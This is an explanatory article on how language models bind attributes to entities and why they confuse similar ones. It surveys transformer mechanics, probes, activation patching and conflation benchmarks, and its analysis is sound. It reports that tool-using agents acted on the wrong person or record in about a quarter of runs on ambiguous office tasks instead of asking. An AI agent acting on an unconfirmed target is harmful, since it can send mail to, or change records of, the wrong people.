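# How language models bind facts to entities and why they confuse similar ones

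## What does it mean to bind a fact to an entity?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. It learns many facts during training, and most of them are about a particular *entity*, such as a person, place, organisation, book or object. Text that refers to an entity is a *mention*, and a property of the entity or something related to it, such as a birthplace or an employer, is an *attribute*. To get a fact right, a model has to connect the right attribute with the right entity. Making this connection is called binding, and there are two kinds.

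A language model given the words "Barack Obama was born in" will normally continue with "Hawaii" or "Honolulu". The answer is not in the prompt but is a *stored fact*, held in the model's *weights*, the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed afterwards. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studies prompts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" Training cannot supply this answer, because the names don't refer to particular people the model could have learned about. The prompt contains everything the model needs, but it also contains a wrong answer that is just as easy to find. Rearranging the same words into "Pete loves pie, Ann loves jam" changes the answer from Ann to Pete, so the model has to track which name goes with which food. This task is called *in-context binding*.

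The two kinds of binding have to happen in different places. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) point out in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* that a link given only in the prompt must be held in the model's *activations*, the temporary numbers it computes for each input, and not in its weights. Their main test requires both kinds of binding. The prompt says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asks which city Bob lives in. To answer "Bangkok", the model has to get Bob's country from the prompt and that country's capital from its weights. If it answers "Paris", it has probably mixed up the two people. If it answers "Phuket", it more likely got the stored fact wrong.

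### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-2, for example, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea, whose name is split into four tokens, "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". No single token identifies Mennea, so the model has to combine all four to identify him.

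The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and sends it through a stack of layers, 48 of them in the version of GPT-2 that Geva and colleagues examined. A layer does not replace the vector. It adds to it:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at token position $i$ after layer $\ell$, and $a_i^{\ell}$ and $m_i^{\ell}$ are the contributions of that layer's attention and its feed-forward part, usually called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron). The running vector at each position, which every layer reads from and writes back to, is called the *residual stream*.

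Attention is the only part of the network that moves information from one position to another. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. At a given position, a head assigns weights to only that position and earlier ones, then adds a transformed mixture of their vectors to the stream. Within "Pietro Mennea", therefore, only the vector at "nea" can draw on the whole name. Geva and colleagues looked for the entity there and found that early layers add many of its attributes, a process called subject enrichment. The same restriction applies to facts in a prompt. In "Ann loves pie", the vector at "pie" can take up information about Ann, but not the other way around.

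The MLP works on each position separately. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out a common way of reading it, as a memory:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_u g(x \cdot k_u)\, v_u$$

Each $k_u$ is a *key*, a pattern that the layer compares with the incoming vector $x$. Each $v_u$ is a *value*. The layer applies a nonlinear function $g$ to the strength of the match and writes $v_u$ into the stream in proportion to the result. (These are different from the keys and values in attention.) On this reading, Mennea's vector would match certain keys, and the layer would write out their values, something like "sprinter" and "Italy". This is a simplification, because a fact need not have its own key and one key may respond to several unrelated patterns. Still, it shows that two entities with similar vectors will match some of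 the same keys, which matters for why models confuse them.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the logits into probabilities. So when a prompt ends "Pietro Mennea was born in", the birthplace has to reach the vector at "in" before the model can produce it. Newer models modify some components, as DeepSeek-V3 does by dividing its MLPs into many "experts", but attention still carries information between positions and the MLPs still process each position separately.

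### What probes and patches can show

Researchers who want to know what these vectors contain have two main tools, and it is easy to read too much into either.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's internal vectors. In its simplest form it computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the vector and $W$ and $b$ are learned in training. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) used such a probe to identify the entity from the vector at the last token of a mention. The probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.9 out of 1. The vectors therefore contained enough information for a linear classifier to tell those entities apart.

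A probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives several reasons for caution. Later layers may never read the information. The probe may also be detecting something that only correlates with the property, so a probe that separates Enrico Fermi from Albert Einstein might detect only "Italian" and "German". A powerful enough probe can also learn the task by itself. To check for this last problem, researchers can train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels. Even with such checks, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends treating probes only as a source of hypotheses for causal tests.

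The usual causal test is *activation patching*, in which a researcher replaces an internal vector in one run of the model with the vector from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite the output of one MLP layer with the saved output from the Louvre run.
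3. See how the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" change.
4. Repeat for the other layers.

If "Rome" leads "Paris" by 5 points without the patch and trails by 1 with it, the patch has an effect of 6 points, and the patched layer carries information about the landmark that the rest of the model uses. The procedure doesn't detect anything the two prompts share, such as the English language and the request for a location, because those stay constant. The results therefore depend on which prompts are compared. If an Italian sentence about the Colosseum replaced the Louvre prompt, the same procedure would locate the parts that track language instead.

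The direction of the patch matters too. Copying activations from a run that gives the right answer into one that does not tests whether they are *sufficient* to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether they are *necessary* to maintain it. The results can differ when two components are involved. If either can do the job alone, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but breaking one has no effect. If the job needs both, breaking either one stops the behaviour, and restoring only one does not bring it back.

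A patch with no effect is thus weak evidence that the model ignores the information. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) reports an extreme case in which models had to infer a task from examples in the prompt. A probe could identify the task with 100% accuracy, but patching any single position transferred the task 0% of the time. Transfer required patching nearly all of the example positions together, so the models did use the information but had spread it across many positions.

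### What counts as conflation

*Conflation* means giving one entity a fact that is true of another, or treating two entities as one. Databases had this problem before language models did. *OK Google, What Is Your Ontology?* (2018) describes it in Freebase, a database of facts that fed Google's Knowledge Graph, where a "conflated object" was a single record linked to facts about more than one entity. The same problem led Google's information panel to give Rachel Abrams, a living *New York Times* reporter, a date of death five years in the past. An engineer can fix a conflated database record by splitting it in two, but a language model has no such record to open, so finding the source of its mix-ups takes probes and patches.

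Conflation takes several forms, and they differ in what makes the entities easy to confuse.

**Several entities share one name.** *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) gives a model documents about different people called Michael Jordan and asks where Michael Jordan was educated. The question has more than one good answer, so a model can reasonably pick the basketball player. It makes an error if it merges the people, as models of the time often did. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) tests for the same error in biographies, using 500 ambiguous names that each fit 4.6 Wikipedia entities on average. Every sentence in a merged biography can be true of someone with that name, even though the biography as a whole describes no real person. *Molecular Facts* (2024) uses the term "entity switch point" for the claim at which a text about one person begins to draw on facts about another.

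**The names are nearly identical.** Unlike "Michael Jordan", the names "Slovakia" and "Slovenia" each make clear which entity the writer means, but they differ by only a few letters and may share tokens.

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) describe two scientists with distinct names but similar biographies in terms that fit both, then add one fact that rules out one of them. They imagine a description of a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity, with Fermi and Einstein as the choices. A model may still pick Einstein because the link between Einstein and relativity is so strong. People make similar mistakes. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this a semantic illusion, a term that *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses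 in discussing hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce.

**A model can swap the attributes of entities in a prompt.** For example, if a prompt mentions Ann and Pete and says that Ann loves pie, the model might answer "Pete" when asked who loves pie. This can happen even if Ann and Pete have nothing in common except their role in the text.

Many factual errors are not conflation. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that three popular models were asked for the title of computer scientist Adam Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the right title or year. If a model makes up a title that belongs to no real dissertation, there is no other entity it could have confused with Kalai. Birthdays are harder to judge because almost any date a model invents will be somebody's birthday, so a match with another person is weak evidence of conflation by itself. A convincing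 case needs a reason to suspect a particular rival entity beforehand, and wrong answers that match that entity's fact more often than chance would predict.

A model can also go wrong by drawing on the entity's own associations. If it says that Obama was born in Chicago, it has given a city where he lived as his birthplace, rather than used a fact about another politician. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) calls false answers that rely on what a model has learned about the subject "associated hallucinations". The term concerns where an answer comes from inside the model, so it could also cover some conflations.

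### Where a mix-up could start

Suppose a model states that the capital of Slovakia is Ljubljana, which is the capital of Slovenia. The model has clearly conflated the two countries, but the error could have arisen in at least four stages of processing, and the sentence alone doesn't show which.

The error may occur in *identifying the entity*. If the vector at the end of "Slovakia" is too similar to the one for "Slovenia", the later steps may work properly and still produce the wrong capital. How early does a model separate two similar entities, and how much does this depend on the name itself rather than the surrounding text?

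Alternatively, the model may read the name correctly, and the fault may lie in how it stores facts. Thousands of facts share the same weights, so learning or changing a fact about one country might disturb the facts about another whose vector matches many of the same keys. This problem does not arise for Pete and Ann, because their tastes were never in the weights.

*Retrieving the attribute* can fail even when the model has identified the right entity and the fact is intact. For a stored fact, some part of the model must select the capital from everything associated with Slovakia and carry it to the end of the prompt. For a fact in the prompt, the model must find which of several candidate attributes goes with a given name. It may do this using the order of the clauses, the words themselves, or something else.

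The last stage is *comparing candidates*, which matters when a question puts two entities side by side. Hu and colleagues designed their test for this stage. They ask a model to choose between two scientists and also ask it about the relevant facts one at a time, which separates missing knowledge from a failure to apply it. For example, a model might give both capitals correctly when asked about each country alone, but choose the wrong country when asked which of the two has Ljubljana as its capital.

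## How often do models confuse similar entities?

In published tests, models confuse two similar entities on anywhere from zero to more than a third of questions. The rate varies greatly between models, but it depends even more on what the prompt contains. A model that mixes up two people from memory can usually tell them apart when the prompt supplies the relevant facts.

### Scientists with similar biographies

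Hu and colleagues call their test of paired scientists Scientist QA. They built it from the profiles of 9,090 scientists who have their own Wikipedia pages. To find pairs that a model might confuse, they removed the names and turned the rest of each profile (occupation, field, awards, education and so on) into a short paragraph. An embedding model, which converts text into a vector that reflects its meaning, then processed each paragraph. The researchers scored every pair of scientists $A$ and $B$ as follows:

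$$s(A,B) = \cos(e_A, e_B) \cdot \frac{n}{n+7}$$

Here $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the two vectors, and their cosine is higher the more closely they point in the same direction. The sparser profile has $n$ attributes, and 7 is the median for all the scientists. The second factor lowers the similarity more for sparse profiles, because two nearly empty profiles can look alike just because they lack detail. A pair with $n = 3$ keeps only 30% of its similarity, while a pair with $n = 21$ keeps 75%.

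About 41 million pairs of scientists are possible, and Hu and colleagues kept the 2,958 with the highest scores. Google's Gemini then wrote a description that fits both scientists in each pair and a fact that rules one out. Removing 33 faulty questions left 2,925. One of the remaining questions describes a theoretical physicist and mathematician who delivered the Gibbs Lecture and became a foreign member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The choices are Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the answer is Witten because Einstein won the prize.

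Hu and colleagues tested each model on two versions of every question, without web search. The names-only version gave the description and the two names, so the model had to recall everything else from its weights. The other version also included both profiles. They ran each model with little reasoning and with more, where reasoning is the text a model generates to work through a problem before answering.

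| Model | Reasoning | Errors, names only | Errors, profiles supplied | Share of names-only errors with both facts known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | low | 23.90% | 0.17% | 60.66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 6.22% | 0% | 36.26% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | off | 37.23% | 3.38% | 55.10% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | on | 10.56% | 0% | 45.31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low | 2.50% | 0% | 78.08% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high | 3.15% | 0% | 80.43% |
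| GPT-5.2 | low | 11.76% | 0% | 57.56% |
| GPT-5.2 | high | 10.26% | 0% | 53.00% |

Given only the scientists' names, the models answered between 2.50% and 37.23% of the questions incorrectly, compared with 50% for random guessing. Supplying the profiles reduced the error rates to at most 3.38%. The models can therefore compare two scientists well when the facts are in the prompt, but they have more trouble when they have to retrieve the decisive fact from their weights and apply it. Gemini's low error rates are hard to compare with the others because Gemini wrote the questions.

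The last column of the table comes from the separate questions about the relevant facts. Each pair had two of these, both yes/no, such as "Did Albert Einstein receive the Nobel Prize in Physics?" and the same question about Witten. A model counts as knowing both facts if it answered both correctly. (Hu and colleagues call these questions probes, but they involve no trained classifier.)

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with little reasoning made 699 errors, which break down like this:

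- On 2,233 questions it knew both facts, and it picked the wrong scientist on 424 of them (19%).
- On 667 questions it knew only one of the facts, and it was wrong on 266 (40%).
- On 25 questions it knew neither, and it was wrong on 9 (36%).

Knowing both facts roughly halved Claude's error rate. But Claude knew both on about three quarters of the questions, so those questions still accounted for 424 of its 699 errors (60.66%).

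Claude could have answered some of the yes/no questions correctly by luck. In each pair, the correct answer is yes to one question and no to the other, so a model guessing at random would get both wrong about as often as both right. Claude got both wrong only 25 times, which suggests that luck explains few of the 2,233 pairs where it got both right.

The answer key might also contain mistakes. The answer often depends on something a scientist did *not* do, and a profile can easily leave out a degree or a prize. All eight model configurations missed the same ten questions, including one with Jennifer Doudna as the answer and Frances Arnold as the rival. The models may share a weakness, or the key may have a few wrong entries. The key is less likely to be wrong for the 424 errors, because in each of them Claude's own answers about the two scientists agreed with it.

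When a model could recall only one of the two facts, it made more errors if the missing fact was the one that ruled out the rival. Claude with little reasoning had an error rate of 42% in that case, compared with 35% when the other fact was missing. For GPT-5.2 with more reasoning, the rates were 46% and 32%. This makes sense, since a model that doesn't recall Einstein's Nobel Prize can't use it to rule him out.

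More reasoning helped some models a lot. Claude's errors fell from 699 to 182. The errors it made despite being able to recall both facts fell by 84%, from 424 to 66, while its other errors fell by 58%, from 275 to 116. The extra reasoning seems to have helped Claude mainly by getting it to apply facts it could already recall. DeepSeek's total errors fell by a similar proportion, but GPT-5.2's fell only from 344 to 300, and Gemini's rose from 73 to 92.

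The problem extends beyond scientists. Hu and colleagues wrote another 1,500 questions in the same format, and GPT-5.2 got 7.2% wrong for athletes, 9.6% for musicians and 17.4% for buildings. It had learned both relevant facts for 85% of the questions in each group, so a difference in what it had learned can't easily explain why it confused buildings more than twice as often as athletes. Fame is not a simple explanation for the errors about scientists either, and standard error detectors spot those errors only somewhat better than chance.

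### Several people with one name

A model can merge people who have nothing in common but a name. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* measured this in models from 2023, so its numbers are now mostly of historical interest. For each of 500 shared names, a search system retrieved five Wikipedia passages, often about different people, and the model had to write a biography using only those passages. The errors therefore concern facts in the prompt rather than those stored in the weights.

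A biography written by Llama 2, an open model from Meta, said that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to another Dick Hanley, who was known for American football. FActScore, the usual way of scoring such texts, splits a biography into single claims and checks each one against Wikipedia. This biography scored 100% because each date is true of one of the two men.

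The study's own measure, D-FActScore, groups all the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, finds the Wikipedia page that fits the group best, and checks the whole group against that page alone. The swimmer's page doesn't support the footballer's death, so merging the two people lowers the score. The difference between the two scores shows how much of a text is true only of someone else with the same name.

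Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 scored 94.8% on the usual measure and 78.4% on the stricter one. Tulu, another open model, scored 91.9% and 83.2%, and ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, scored 98.3% and 92.1%. ChatGPT did better because it usually wrote a separate biography for each person, averaging 2.2 biographies for 2.3 people. Llama covered an average of 1.7 people and presented them as one.

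A larger model barely helped. On an automated version of the stricter measure, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters scored 86.4%, and the smaller model scored 86.0%. The prompt may have encouraged merging, since it asked for a biography of "the person" and each worked example covered one person. But a model could have followed the instruction by writing about one Dick Hanley and ignoring the other.

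True information about the wrong entity can displace an answer that a model already has. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 959 multiple-choice questions with a true statement that did not apply to it. In 192 cases the statement was about a different entity with the same name, and in the others it was about a different year or place. When models saw the misleading statement with a question they had answered correctly without help, they switched to the answer it suggested 29.3% of the time. When the prompt also included the correct fact, the rate fell to 0.9%.

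These figures combine all three kinds of mismatch, so the rate for shared names alone could be higher or lower. Some of the switching may also come from a reasonable assumption that the supplied statement was meant to be relevant. But Wang and colleagues also asked the models directly, in a separate task using 200 of the questions, whether the statement applied. The models identified the mismatch only 62.4% of the time, and on the questions where they did, they still chose the misleading answer 20.3% of the time. As with the scientists, the models could make the right judgement when asked for it separately but fail to use it in answering.

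When a model has to decide whether two records describe the same person, its accuracy depends mostly on the evidence in the records. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) tested five models on historical people from the Mongol world. Given only names, every model scored zero on five pairs of different people with identical names, because nothing in two identical names can show that they belong to different people. When the models also had evidence such as dates and family ties, the only failure left on these pairs was a case where a model declined to decide. The test is tiny, but a larger one supports the same conclusion. In *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model given both records in the prompt reached an F1 score of 98.23% at matching them.

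A strong similarity can mislead a model even when it has records to compare. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) used two Claude models to look for duplicate entries in a database of transportation researchers. It gave them 372 pairs of entries with the same surname and first initial and at least two co-authors in common. Both models were highly confident that seven of the pairs were duplicates, but one of those pairs was two different people, Jeongheon Kim and Jaeik Kim, who had plainly different given names but shared co-authors.

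### Names one letter apart

Very similar names are harder to study because a test has to separate confusion about the name from other confusion. The largest test of such names, AmBench, measures whether models recognise them as personal names, which is a narrower question than whether models conflate similar entities. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which uses more than 12,000 real human names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. Recognising these as personal names matters when companies use models to remove private information from documents.

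Pham and colleagues give the example of the surname Adomite, which resembles the mineral adamite. They put it into a short text about finding "traces of Adomite at the work site", followed by a sentence about a culprit who had stayed there for a few days. Popular models labelled Adomite a substance, although no substance of that name exists. For their benchmark, they wrote two-sentence texts that made sense with either a person or a thing, and put each name into five of them.

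GPT-5 recognised 97% of common first names but only 72% of the unusual ones, and 12% of those that resembled minerals. GPT-5-mini recognised 86% of the unusual names overall. The surrounding words also had some effect. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash classified at least 10% of the names in each unusual group differently from one text to another, although the texts followed the same pattern.

People also found the task difficult. In a survey, 204 volunteers correctly classified 66% of a selection of names that models often got wrong, compared with 97% of ordinary names. The texts were deliberately ambiguous, so some of the models' errors are understandable. Newer models have also closed much of the gap. Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash, which Pham and colleagues added after the paper's acceptance, recognised 92% to 93% of the unusual names.

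These errors are *type confusion*, which means assigning an entity to the wrong category. A model that takes Adomite for a mineral has misread the name, but it hasn't necessarily attributed any fact about adamite to a person. Some of the errors aren't misclassifications, because the model left the name out of its answer. AmBench therefore gives evidence about how models identify entities, but only indirect evidence about mix-ups within a category, such as Slovakia and Slovenia.

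### Why test rates differ from everyday rates

None of these percentages estimates how often models confuse entities in ordinary use. Scientist QA is the clearest case, because its pairs are roughly the most similar 1 in every 14,000, and each question names the scientist that the model might confuse with the right answer. Someone asking about Edward Witten would not normally mention Einstein as an alternative. Many people also use models that can search the web, which should reduce confusion, since the models did well when the prompt included profiles.

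However, the error rates in Scientist QA may not be an upper limit. All the scientists in the test have Wikipedia pages, so models have probably seen more text about them than about most people. Models might make more errors on questions about a local official or a little-known researcher, even if nobody mentions a rival.

The choice of tasks matters just as much for AI agents, which carry out actions such as sending emails. Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, gave agents 60 artificial office tasks, including requests like "email Alex about the launch" where more than one Alex might fit. The agents always chose the right kind of action, but with methods that let them act directly, they acted on the wrong person or record in 24% to 26% of runs. When a task had no single correct target, the test counted any action as an error because the agent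 should have asked. Including fewer of those tasks would have lowered the rate. Methods that made the agent identify the target before acting eliminated the errors, but the agents completed fewer tasks because they stopped to ask for clarification.

Another reason for caution is that neither study tested the newest models. Hu and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. Wang and colleagues used two of these, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to check their questions, but the six models they tested were older open ones with at most 32 billion parameters. Current models may well make fewer of these errors, as the newer Gemini models did on AmBench.

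The problem had not disappeared by late 2026. Jäger (2026), in *Candidate warns voters not to rely on AI for election info*, reported that a candidate in British Columbia's provincial election found ChatGPT confusing her with other women several times, days before the vote. The incident involved a real person and a product in everyday use, but we can't estimate an error rate from it without knowing how often ChatGPT described her, or other candidates, correctly. That would require a representative sample of real questions about people.

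## How does a model work out which entity a name refers to?

When a name is split into several tokens, the model has to combine them before it can use anything it has learned about the person. If several people share a name, it also has to work out from the surrounding text which one the writer means.

### Gathering the pieces of a name

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) used activation patching on two of Google's open Gemma 2 models and found that attention heads in the early layers merge the parts of a name into the vector at its last token. Later heads move attributes from that vector to the end of the prompt.

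How much of the name ends up in that one vector? Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested this by making models write the name back out:

1. Run a model on a news sentence and save the vector at the last token of a name, at a chosen layer.
2. Feed the vector into the same model as if it were an input token, together with a learned "task vector" that prompts the model to write a name.
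3. Count a success only if the output matches the original name exactly.

The researchers trained only the task vector. They used the same one for every name at a given layer, so it could not contain the answers.

The best models reproduced up to 65% of the names, and vectors from the middle layers worked best. When Morand and colleagues replaced the names with random sequences of three tokens, the success rate was only 9%. The models therefore treat a name as a unit rather than simply recording the tokens they have just read. A name's frequency in a large collection of training text mattered more than its length in tokens.

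The errors bear more directly on conflation. "Guenther Huber" came out as "Peter Huber", "M. Waugh" as "J. Waugh", and "Kim Pan Keun" as "Lee Dong-kook". Each vector seems to have kept some information about the person, such as a surname or a likely nationality, but not enough to identify the individual. Another failure, "Rangoon" coming out as "Yangon", was not a mistake about identity, because both names refer to the same city.

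A blurred vector may not cause a wrong answer, because the model can usually attend to the name itself. When the prompt also included the original sentence, the success rate for Phi-2, a small open model from Microsoft, rose from 64% to 93%. The test also measured whether a model could spell a name, not whether it could recall facts about the person. A model that writes "Peter Huber" in this test might still distinguish the two men when it answers questions about them.

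### Telling two Georgias apart

Even a complete name can be ambiguous. "Georgia" is a country and a US state, and only the context shows which one a sentence is about. Sakata and colleagues measured how well models use that context by running about 160,000 sentences with labelled entities through GPT-2, two sizes of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral.

Sakata and colleagues gave the model each sentence twice in a row and used the vectors from the second copy. In "Georgia borders Turkey", the model can't use "Turkey" when it processes the first "Georgia", because attention doesn't reach later words. By the second "Georgia", it has processed the whole sentence once, so it can use "Turkey" to work out which Georgia is meant.

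They then checked whether mentions of the same entity had similar vectors. For Barack Obama, they averaged the vectors of all his mentions to find a centre, and used such centres to sort the vectors into clusters. Two scores describe the result:

- *Purity* is the share of the vectors in Obama's cluster that really come from mentions of him. It falls if mentions of Michelle Obama end up there too.
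- *Inverse purity* is the share of all his mentions that land in his cluster. It falls if "Obama" lands there but "the former president" doesn't.

With purity $P$ and inverse purity $I$, the combined score is $F_1 = 2PI/(P+I)$, which is high only if both are high.

With this method, even random vectors get a nearly perfect score when they have thousands of dimensions, so a high score would not be meaningful. Random vectors with few dimensions score almost zero, so Sakata and colleagues reduced every vector to 20 dimensions. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters still scored 0.90, only 3% below its score with all 4,096 dimensions, so the information about identity takes up a small part of the vector.

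The reduction used linear discriminant analysis, which picks the directions that best separate labelled groups. The scores therefore show how well the entities *can* be separated, but not whether the rest of the model uses those 20 dimensions.

Sakata and colleagues also wanted to know how the scores changed as the names got harder. They measured the ambiguity of a mention by its entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

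Here $p_i$ is the proportion of cases in which the mention refers to entity $i$. If "Oxford" meant the university half the time and the city the other half, $H$ would be 0.69. With a split of 95% to 5%, it would be only 0.20, because a guess would usually be right. The opposite difficulty is variability, where one entity has very different names, such as "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby" for the same team. Sakata and colleagues measured variability by the number of letters that must be changed to turn one name into the other.

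Plotting F1 against difficulty gives a curve, and the area under it (AUC) is roughly the average score across easy and hard cases.

| Type of difficulty | Best layer, all five models | Llama 2 7B, layer 0 | Llama 2 7B, layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous mentions | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Variable mentions | 0.66 to 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.81 |

At layer 0, before any attention, the vectors for the two Georgias are mixed together. By layer 8, a quarter of the way through the model, they are clearly separate. The scores peak at about that depth. For variable mentions, they fall again in later layers, possibly because those layers are preparing the next word.

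The table's two rows aren't directly comparable, because the ambiguity scores group the data by mention and the variability scores group it by entity. But very different names for the same entity clearly cause errors. Llama 2 7B scored only 0.5 for the Spanish basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés.

A model may link different spellings of a famous entity's name even earlier. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) looked for "entity cells", single neurons in the early layers that each stand for one entity. In the open model Qwen2.5-7B, most misspellings and rephrasings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron in layer 2, and the name of Paris in several languages led to the same neuron in layer 1. The pattern was much less consistent in other model families, so it may not be a general mechanism.

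There are two reasons to think Sakata and colleagues' scores overstate how well models identify entities in ordinary use. First, ordinary text appears only once, so at the first "Georgia" a model has to rely on what came before. It can still work out which Georgia is meant at a later position, but the vector at the name itself will hold less information about it. Second, an average over thousands of entities is little evidence of how a model handles the few pairs that are really easy to confuse. As Sakata and colleagues point out, their method can't detect a confusion between two people if only one of them is in the data.

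### Does better separation give better answers?

If poorly separated vectors cause models to mix up facts, models should answer questions more accurately about entities whose vectors are well separated. Sakata and colleagues tested this in two experiments and found a link in both, though not a strong one.

In the first experiment, they gave Llama 2 7B prompts such as "[X] was founded in", filling in each of an organisation's names. For 20 organisations that each had similar names, the most common answer made up 71% of the answers on average. For 20 organisations that each had very different names, the figure was only 39%. So the model often treats two names for one organisation as if they belonged to different ones. However, the experiment measured whether the answers agreed, not whether they were right. An organisation's unusual names are probably also rarer in the training data, which could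 make the answers less consistent even if the vectors were perfectly separate.

The other experiment was closer to a causal test. The researchers took the vector for a mention of an entity, such as San Diego, and patched it in place of X in the question "Does X refer to A or B?", with San Diego and San Francisco as the options. Llama 2 13B chose correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the model can use the information about identity in the vector. But the correlation between an entity's separation score and the accuracy was only 0.18, so the score doesn't help much in predicting whether the model will identify the entity.

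### How a model registers that a name is familiar

Besides working out who a name refers to, a model computes a simpler signal of whether it knows the entity at all. Ferrando and colleagues found this signal with *sparse autoencoders*, networks that break a model's vectors down into a large set of directions, with only a few active at once. Many of these directions correspond to something a person can recognise.

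They asked the Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. For each direction, they calculated

$$s = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}}$$

where each $f$ is the fraction of entities of that kind for which the direction is active at the last token of the name. Some directions were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones, and the best of them worked for all four types. They appear in the middle layers, from about layer 9 of the smaller Gemma model.

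To test whether the model uses these directions, Ferrando and colleagues added them to the residual stream, a technique known as steering:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha d$$

Here $d$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The chat version of the smaller Gemma normally declines to answer some questions about unfamiliar entities. Adding the "unknown" direction made it refuse nearly all of 100 such questions for each entity type, and it even declined to say where LeBron James was born. Adding the "known" direction had the opposite effect. When asked about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, the model said his birthday was August 1, 1994.

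The push was about twice the length of the vector it was added to, so steering alone might exaggerate the direction's normal role. But the researchers also changed the weights so that no part of the model could write to the "unknown" direction. Refusals then fell sharply, which suggests that refusal depends on that direction. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama 3.1.

The signal also affects recall. Adding the "unknown" direction made the later heads that extract attributes attend less to the name, and adding the "known" direction made them attend more. If a model wrongly registers a name as familiar, it could therefore search for facts it doesn't have.

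Newer models have a similar signal. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, found that steering the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 along one familiarity direction could raise refusals about well-known entities from 24% to 100% and lower refusals about unknown ones from 73% to zero. The results also suggest that familiarity can be a matter of degree. In seven models trained specially on Polish, the familiarity scores of Polish people and cities rose with their Wikipedia page views, and the average correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.57. In the five Gemma and Qwen models, the correlation was at most 0.11.

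### When an unfamiliar name resembles a familiar one

When asked about a stranger whose name is close to a famous person's, a model might decline to answer, make something up, or conflate the two by giving the stranger a fact about the famous person.

Ferrando and colleagues give a few examples that suggest models distinguish famous names from slightly altered ones. "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine" all activate the "unknown" direction. Most misspellings of "Barack Obama", however, lead to the same neuron as the correct spelling. These results come from different models and could both be right, since a model might represent a spelling as unfamiliar and still connect it with the famous person. That would help with a misspelling but would be a mistake if the name belonged to a real person called Joordan.

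Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, ran a larger test on four versions of the Polish model Bielik. It compared 42 famous names with 42 invented ones, such as "Roman Lewandowicz" (which resembles the footballer Robert Lewandowski's name), in each of four groups (athletes, cities, writers and musicians). A measure of how concentrated MLP activity was separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. AUROC is the chance that the measure ranks a random famous name above a random invented one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Famous athletes were just as easy to tell from real but obscure ones, so the measure isn't simply detecting strange strings of letters.

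Brzezinka counted only two refusals and one hedged reply among the models' 2,520 answers about athletes, even though two thirds of the answers were about obscure or invented ones. The answers about people like Lewandowicz would be the real test of conflation, but Brzezinka graded only those about famous athletes, so we don't know how often the models attributed Lewandowski's career to invented athletes.

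*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked many models about fictional researchers, founders and competition medallists. Frontier models almost always refused to answer or gave no sign of recognising the names, while smaller open models were more likely to make up details.

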